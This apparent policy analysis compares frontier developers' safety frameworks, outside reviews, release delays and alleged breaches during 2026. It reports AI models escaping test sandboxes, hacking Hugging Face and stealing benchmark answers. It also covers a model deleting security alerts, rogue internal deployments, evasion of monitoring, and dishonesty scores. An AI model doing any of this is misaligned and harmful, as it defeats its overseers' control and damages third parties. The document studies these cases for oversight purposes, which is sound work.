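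Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its models have improved. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the misalignment risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. For Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August the misalignment rating had risen to "low". Anthropic would have had little reason to raise the rating if it wrote these reports only for show.

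Anthropic's roadmap lists safety goals with dates, and the company records which ones it has completed. It sets the dates in advance, so outsiders can see when it is late, which they can't do with a description of safeguards already in place. But when the company marks a goal complete, it is usually claiming only that a safeguard exists. If the goal were to monitor all internal use by October, completing it would mean that the monitoring was running, but wouldn't show how much the monitoring catches. The company also chooses the goals and decides when it has met them.

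### The nearest equivalents at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three leading developers disclosed less detail and made different kinds of claims. Google said further tests had confirmed that its Deep Think update was safe to launch, which is a claim that its safeguards were sufficient. It did not describe the safeguards or give a success rate, so readers cannot check the claim from what it disclosed.

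xAI set a numerical standard for a safeguard in advance, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did in the documents above. Its limit is answering one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI treats a model that meets this standard as protected enough to release, at least against that danger. This leaves less room to argue afterward that a poor result is good enough, but xAI doesn't explain in the rule why 5% is safe and 6% is not, and the result depends on how much pressure the questions put on the safeguard. An 8.5% failure rate like Astra's would exceed xAI's limit on the same test, but the tests differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

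Meta's framework promises to mitigate a risk before release, but that promise isn't evidence that a safeguard exists. METR's outside assessment of four developers gives better evidence about Meta and about how Google monitors its own models internally.

### METR's review of the August report

METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, the one on misalignment in October and the one on AI research in November. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, relied solely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

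The outside reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, which Anthropic would presumably prefer as the explanation. They judged that the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

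Simple arithmetic shows why the reason matters. Anthropic's argument is roughly that three things would have to go wrong together:

$$R = c \times m \times f$$

Here $c$ is the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe unnoticed, $m$ the chance that it would try, and $f$ the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. With invented values of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the risk is 0.002, or one in 500. If the next model is more capable and $c$ rises to 0.5, the risk becomes one in 20, even though the safeguards are no weaker. A risk that is low because $c$ is low stays low only until a more capable model arrives. METR's other work suggests that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before.

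The reviewers thought the benchmark Anthropic relied on for covert capabilities was a poor measure of a model's ability to evade its monitoring, because it missed kinds of behaviour that later appeared in real incidents. Some incidents also fit a category that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that this cast doubt on the whole argument for expecting few such cases. They recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring from end to end with people playing the attacker, and that it add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

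Other reviewers have looked at other parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI research. In July, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a trial review of the February report's treatment of chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months.

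| Part of Anthropic's report | Anthropic's rating of the risk | What the outside reviewer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, February 2026 | Very low | METR: the report did not adequately support the rating |
| Chemical and biological weapons, February 2026 | Very small but not negligible for known weapons; low but quite uncertain for new ones | SecureBio: agreed |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | METR: agreed, mainly because of limited capabilities |
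| AI research, August 2026 | Low | METR: agreed, but the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

The reviewers accepted most of the ratings and objected more to the reasoning behind them. The same was true of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. An insensitive test can miss a badly aligned model, so a clean result from it is weak evidence that the model is safe. It would be fair to summarize any of these reviews as "experts agree that the risk is low", but that summary would leave out the objections to the reasoning, which matter most for the next model.

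### One assessment at four companies

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is the closest thing to a direct comparison of developers' internal practice. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

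Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a single public report after the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose. Because the assessment covered whole companies, it could include unreleased models and didn't have to wait for a release.

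METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March, AI agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected the potential robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

METR asked four companies the same questions over the same month, which seems well suited to studying convergence, but it tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Readers therefore learn about the group but little about how its members differ. METR might word its conclusion about the group the same way even if three of the companies monitored nearly all internal use and the fourth monitored almost none.

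METR disclosed other limits. A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so outsiders can't know whether any company besides the four named in the report took part. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on its earlier arrangements. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A second round could show whether the companies' practices had moved closer together, but only if METR published results for each company.

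Two companies have already allowed narrower tests. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's equivalent system. Each test found several new vulnerabilities. This is modest evidence of convergence in practice, since both companies let outsiders look for weaknesses in the same kind of safeguard within seven months. The tests also confirm that both systems exist, but the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how often the systems work.

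### What redaction does to the evidence

Companies have legitimate reasons for redacting these documents. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text from its pilot report that would help people misuse its models, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. METR and an internal team read the full text and commented on the cuts, which METR (2025) found justified on balance. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria. Secrets can also leak through reviewers. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

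Even a justified cut can change the impression a report gives. The internal version of the August report described past cases of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and how the monitoring had responded. After reading these, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the monitoring was weaker and two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the redacted points. As Brinsa describes, the section on AI research was also less reassuring in the private version. Anthropic may not have intended this in either case, but anyone choosing what to cut from a report on their own failings will probably find good reasons to cut some of them.

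Most of the key evidence is redacted from outside reviewer METR's November study of the pace of research at Anthropic. But METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than silence. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way.

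Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then form their own views instead of having to trust the evaluator, and could notice if a company had hired an overly friendly one. Rival companies would also benefit. They find it hard to share detailed safety information privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from published documents, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy those methods. If that is right, redaction both hides convergence in practice and slows it.

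Redaction also adds to the disadvantage open companies face when compared with secretive ones. In the four-company pilot, METR's report mentioned a redaction only if METR considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some of the colourful detail supporting its main claims was removed without a note.

Anthropic has since given METR stronger rights. In October it announced that six METR employees would get roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team, with a few exceptions such as customer data and the design of its models. Anthropic can't stop the METR team from publishing. It can require the removal of information in categories agreed in advance, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them. But METR may say how much access it had. Other reviewers get less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company decides what reviewers see and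 must approve what they publish.

### What a review adds, and who has had one

Some of the benefit of outside review comes before the reviewer has found anything, because companies notice problems when they have to explain themselves to someone who doesn't share their assumptions. In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts of its models' work to share with METR, it discovered a set that its earlier search had missed. One contained the fourth of the break-ins described above. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious. During the 2025 pilot, METR's questions had exposed an internal misunderstanding about whether Anthropic's training might stop a model's written reasoning from revealing harmful aims.

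A reviewer can also get a report changed. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report three weeks after the first, and METR published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences. A reviewer can tell the public which of a company's reasons matter most to its conclusion, as METR did when it attributed the low risk to limited capabilities.

Cotra considers companies' safety claims too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute, and thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence. The monitoring tests at Anthropic and OpenAI produced such evidence, and the public arguably learned more from them about whether a safeguard works than it would have from another careful reading of a risk report.

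The reviewer's independence also matters. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, because the pooled or government funding Anthropic would prefer doesn't exist. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. METR and other non-profits are discussing doing some of this work with their own money, which seems healthier if they can afford it.

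Few developers have had their own reports reviewed. METR published five reviews of company risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all of Anthropic's reports. SecureBio's review was also of Anthropic. Anthropic commissions such reviews voluntarily, and as of the August report, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request them. OpenAI has let outsiders test its monitoring and investigate the Hugging Face hack, and in 2025 METR reviewed its methods for testing an open-weight model. For Google and Meta, METR's main published work is the shared pilot, with its deliberately blurred comparisons. California's law doesn't require any of these companies to commission a review. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI, as companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

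## Delayed, paused and restricted releases, and what caused them

When a company holds back a finished model, customers wait or go to a competitor, whereas it can write a framework, publish a risk report and invite reviewers in without losing a sale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, measures the effect of a delay in lead time. He wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead.

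Because a company gives something up when it delays a release, a delay is better evidence that it takes safety seriously than a document is. If a framework has never changed a release date, even over years when models improved enormously, it may have no effect on what the company does.

It may also be doing what its designers wanted, since a company that always has its protections ready in time never has to delay.

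### When a framework causes a delay

Suppose a model called Heron is ready to sell on 1 May. Its developer's framework requires a filter and other safeguards, which staff finish on 20 May. Hackers broke into the company's servers in April, and the repairs take until 18 May. The developer launches Heron on 20 May and announces that its framework delayed the launch by 19 days. But the repairs would have delayed the launch until 18 May even without a framework, so the framework added only two days.

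Let $T_m$ be the date on which the model is otherwise ready, $T_s$ the date on which the required safeguards are ready, and $T_o$ the date on which any other obstacle is gone. The delay due to the framework is:

$$D = \max(T_m, T_s, T_o) - \max(T_m, T_o)$$

If the staff had started on the safeguards in January and finished them in April, $D$ would be zero, even though Heron would have had the same safeguards for the same reason.

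Outsiders rarely know any of these dates except the launch, so they have to rely on rougher signs. Four checks help:

- **Did the developer name its framework?** This is easy to look up, but a company can credit its framework for free.
- **Did a threshold decision come first?** If the company published the decision before the delay was over, it is less likely to have invented the reason afterwards.
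- **Is another cause available?** Models are late for many reasons, including bugs, security incidents, disappointing results and government pressure.
- **What work actually stopped?** A company can postpone a launch and go on using the model internally, or postpone one training run and continue the research that makes the next one better.

### OpenAI's Astra and the pause after the Hugging Face hack

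Astra is the clearest case so far of a company attributing a delay to its safety framework. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical classification and wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It released the model on 3 September.

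OpenAI named its framework, published a threshold decision while the work was still going on, and explained what it was waiting for. It did not say how late Astra was, because it had never published a planned release date. On 7 August OpenAI still called Astra an upcoming model. Even if it could have launched Astra that day, the decision delayed the release by at most 27 days, and possibly by much less.

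OpenAI separately paused some frontier training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the hack. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It attributed the pause to the hack, and a company without any framework would have had the same reason to stop. Its September announcement gives no start date, so it doesn't show how much the pause overlapped with the decision about Astra.

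OpenAI held back a group of larger training runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks while it set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones on 1 September. This delay is the hardest to attribute because both the hack and the possible Critical rating were good reasons for higher standards. The framework lengthened the large run's delay only if OpenAI would have restarted it sooner in response to the hack alone, for example after two weeks.

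The September release was also partial. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back a model with similar skills for longer, and said its framework did not require this. Staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first that Anthropic had required before wide internal use of a model. In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

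Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic reported its cybersecurity tests separately from its tests for the threats that the policy discusses, and concluded that the catastrophic risks it assessed under the policy were low. The policy therefore gave Anthropic no reason to withhold the model.

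OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold led it to hold Astra back, while Anthropic's policy required no such restriction for Mythos Preview. Yet within five months, both companies gave defenders early access to their models' strongest hacking abilities and made everyone else wait. Their practices converged even though their frameworks differed, most likely because both companies saw the same danger. Comparing only the frameworks would miss this important similarity, and counting only the delays that companies attributed to their frameworks would leave out Anthropic's restriction.

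The length of Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models depends on the starting date used. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October reply to a critic in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. He wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

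The delay was probably shorter than four months, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time to test the model anyway. Six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the system card. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched the model on the day it published the card, the delay was between two and three months, which is still a long time in this industry. A company might also restrict a new model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, and outsiders cannot easily rule that out.

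A delay like this helps defenders only until another developer releases a similar model. By October, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

### Restrictions that came from the government

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. The Fable line was soon back on the market, and Vonk (2026, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*) was already working with Fable 5.1 by 12 September. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at the government's request.

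An order leaves a company little choice, so the suspension doesn't show how Anthropic would have acted on its own. OpenAI's compliance is slightly more informative, because a company can refuse a request, though it may face consequences later. Neither restriction is evidence that a framework works, even though both would look just like company caution on a chart of release dates.

Government pressure may also be less visible than it was here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

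Amodei wants the government to have the power to block commercial releases and internal training, through a defined process that avoids secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because no one can measure the risks well. Even a contested order would help outsiders work out what caused a delay, provided the government published the order's date and the reasons for it.

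### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Amodei announced several restraints at once in an essay on 30 November, and some news reports merged them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins with a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. However, the passages that Johnson quotes, together with other reports, describe four separate steps:

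- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found that they were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that the company could better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment.
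- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the steps Anthropic had taken "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a start on the legislation he proposes. These steps are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders thought wise than of what its framework requires, especially since the company had removed its commitment to pause nine months earlier.

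Before it postponed pretraining and paused the release, Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it met its threshold for automated AI research. Postponing pretraining to improve security and alignment is a reasonable response. The release pause fits less well, because classifiers that catch misuse by customers do little about a company automating its own research. The remaining promises in Anthropic's policy did not clearly require either step. One of them applies when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and Amodei's remark about how close the American companies are suggests that Anthropic would not claim this.

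Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pretraining delay. Outsiders had reason to wonder, because rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Five days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nothing public connects this discovery to the delay, but a reader checking for other causes on 30 November could not have known that there was any truth in the rumours.

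The fourth check is what work stopped. Anthropic continued to sell all its existing models. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, put the pretraining delay into its model of AI progress. The group estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two or three days later, about 6% of the six-week delay, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low.

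Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model could come out a month late while the research behind dangerous capabilities, at Anthropic and elsewhere, loses almost no time. The same forecasters expect a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which got less attention. They estimate that if a company kept up the wait while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These numbers depend on a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Slowing the use of a model in research affects every later model, while postponing one training run mostly affects that run.

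Anthropic also gave up some research effort. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and it was moving more than 100 others. Such moves would be hard to fake for long, because Anthropic's staff talk to journalists and change employers.

### Earlier cases and other developers

Developers held back models before they had safety frameworks. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months because it worried about misuse. The company published its Preparedness Framework more than four years later.

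In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed it because researchers had made an unexpected advance. In July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again for additional safety tests. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Because Altman had given a planned date, outsiders could measure the second delay at about three weeks, which they can't do for Astra. He did not mention the framework when he announced the second delay, and OpenAI did not publish its finding that the model fell short of the High level until it released the model.

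There seems to be no public record of a delay at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that was attributed to a safety framework. Meta postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that this was because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Google and Meta had some of the same reasons to pause as OpenAI. Johnson reports that their models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped internal testing environments in the summer of 2026.

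The absence of announced delays is weak evidence that these three companies are less careful. A company behind the leaders reaches dangerous capabilities later and can see which safeguards others needed. A model that follows a competitor's will also rarely trigger Meta's framework, because of its "uniquely enable" condition. Still, every known safety delay since 2025 comes from two of the five companies, which counts against the view that all five now manage risk alike.

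| Case | Framework named as the reason? | Threshold decision first? | Other causes | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, open-weight model, July–August 2025 | No | No, it came with the release | Ordinary technical delay | Release, for about three weeks |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | No, explicitly ruled out | No | Possibly computing costs | General release; selected partners had access |
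| Anthropic, Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Not relevant | Government order | Availability of the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | No | Rated High, but timing unclear | Government request | Some access |
| OpenAI, training pause, summer 2026 | No | Unclear | Hugging Face hack | Certain frontier training, for two weeks |
| OpenAI, Astra, August–September 2026 | Yes | Yes, on 7 August | Hugging Face hack | Parts of development and release, for at most 27 days |
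| Anthropic, new frontier models, announced November 2026 | Described as voluntary | Yes, but for a different risk | Unknown | General release |
| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 to January 2027 | Described as voluntary | Yes, for AI research | Amodei denied any incident | One pretraining run, for at least six weeks |

### Delays that nobody sees

The table includes only what companies or governments made public. Without Amodei's essay, outsiders would have had almost no way to notice Anthropic's delays. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone following those releases would have seen no sign of a delay. Anthropic had not announced a name or launch date for its next model, so it had no public deadline to miss.

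Some models may never be released. Mills (2026) reported on the fears of staff at two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. If a company quietly abandons a model for safety reasons, it may not publish a system card. Abandoning a model would be the most expensive form of caution, but it would leave less public evidence than a two-week pause.

Safeguard work planned in advance also doesn't show up as a delay. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold in June can schedule two months of safeguard work in April and May and release the model on schedule. Another company that does the same work at the last minute announces a two-month delay, and looks more serious even though the first company managed the risk better. Counting delays therefore rewards poor planning, and will do so more as companies gain experience with their frameworks.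 If announced delays became rarer over the next two years, that could mean either that the frameworks had failed or that companies had learned to work with them.

Announcing a delay can also benefit a company, which can offset the cost that made the delay convincing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), 11 days after they began trading. The rise may have had other causes, and Anthropic could not have counted on it, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. They may have taken it as a sign that the next model would be very powerful, in which case the announcement could also have served as advertising.

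Anthropic had other reasons to want good publicity. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei was also asking legislators to adopt rules like the ones he said Anthropic was beginning to follow.

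A publicized delay can still be sincere. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on other companies noticing what Anthropic does. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. A secret delay could not have this effect. If he is right, announced delays might help companies' conduct converge, and we should see other developers begin to postpone training or releases for similar reasons over the next year.

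Outsiders could better judge a company's claims about delays if the company gave its planned dates to someone independent before it tested a model. The METR employees who now work inside Anthropic with broad access may be able to record when Anthropic intends to begin a training run or launch a model, and later report which dates changed and what reason staff gave at the time. Their reports would reveal delays that were never announced, claimed delays that never happened, and cases where the company avoided a delay by doing its safeguard work early enough.

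January will provide a simpler test. Amodei has promised to extend the pretraining delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security, but has not published what would satisfy him. If pretraining begins on schedule, outsiders will not know whether the work was finished or the company had waited as long as it was willing to. A further delay would be more convincing evidence, particularly if a competitor had released a stronger model in the meantime.

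## Alleged breaches of companies' own frameworks

Outsiders allege breaches by arguing that something a company did doesn't match a clause of its framework, whereas a company that announces a safety delay presents itself as keeping its word. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has made most of the accusations against the leading developers. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on any of them.

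### GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks that come with that rating in one column and the required safeguards in another. The safeguards include protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks column is more qualified, describing models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

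OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The monitoring didn't run in real time, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI added a note that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence of such autonomy in this model.

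The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. So did Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, according to Gallagher. The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

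OpenAI's reading is possible, because protections against misalignment do seem meant to address the danger in the neighbouring column, which involves long-range autonomy. But the column listing what OpenAI must do doesn't mention autonomy, and OpenAI conceded that a reader could take that column literally. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI would probably lose this argument.

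Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for that and relied on substitutes. Its system card contains evidence on both sides. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of attacks in several stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that it was still finding new results after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off.

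OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material improvement in performance, and the Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 seems material by most standards. Google at first told the Midas Project that the company's evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model.

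A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

Google's second answer relied on additional safety evaluations. If Google ran them before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and only published the results late. If it ran them after the Midas Project asked, or if they did not cover the dangerous capabilities in its framework, the breach would be more serious. Google has the dates of the tests and the name of the underlying model, which would largely settle the question.

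### The 50% limit at xAI

xAI allegedly breached its own numerical limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. Gallagher reports that one week after publishing the limit in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. Her argument seems stronger, at least if the limit exists to catch models that might deceive the people supervising them. A coding model that falsely reports that its tests passed is a problem of exactly that kind. California's law was not yet in force, so the release could not have violated it.

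xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49% and places it just below the threshold. The second statement makes sense only if 49% is the rate of dishonesty, so she probably meant that. On that reading the model met the limit by a single percentage point, and xAI could deploy it without breaking the rule.

### Anthropic's discussion of Mythos Preview

The accusation against Anthropic concerns a deadline. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest risk report in two situations:

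- Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those the report covered. The discussion was then due at deployment.
- Anthropic used a model internally that posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". The discussion was then due within 30 days.

Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, when it announced the model. An outside critic pointed out that Anthropic's launch partners had received access weeks earlier, and argued that this was already a public deployment. Another reader replied that "public" naturally means any member of the public can use the model, which was not the case. But in its system card, Anthropic applied the rule on public deployment to the April release, which was also restricted to selected organisations. It is hard to see why the April release would count as public if the earlier one did not.

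The critic was less sure about the 30-day rule. Counting from 24 February, the discussion was due around 26 March, so Anthropic would have been 12 days late. But the deadline applied only if the model's added risk was "significant", and Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The policy also did not specify when Anthropic had to decide whether a model qualified. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered either claim.

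The critic thought the delay itself mattered little for safety, but that an organisation unable to follow its own checklist might also fail at harder tasks. That seems about right. Publishing a discussion 12 days late is a much smaller failing than missing safeguards, though each would count as one breach in a simple tally.

### The Hugging Face attack as evidence about practice

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. They used an unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that it ran the models with reduced safeguards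 to test their full abilities. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which would have required the company to halt further development under its framework. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this but promised a technical report.

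Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One of the threshold's two definitions requires flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have demonstrated the most severe kind. The other requires a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal, and doesn't mention severity. The attack arguably fits this second definition better, though OpenAI could answer that the strategy was not new or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target. OpenAI first used the Critical rating six weeks later, for a different model, Astra.

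Johnston also returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex from the misalignment safeguards because the model lacked long-range autonomy, but these models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now. The question is fair, but the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the clause, which applies to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI might reasonably say that a security test doesn't count as such a deployment.

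The attack shows more about OpenAI's practice than about its compliance, because judging compliance requires interpreting its framework. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the models, and its monitoring did not stop them. OpenAI had written in February that it was accelerating work on its protections for internal use, but the protections it had in place by July were not enough.

Similar failures occurred at companies with quite different frameworks. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable breakouts within days, and Google's models also escaped their test environments that summer. The companies' practices in this area were similarly inadequate, which none of the framework comparisons would have revealed.

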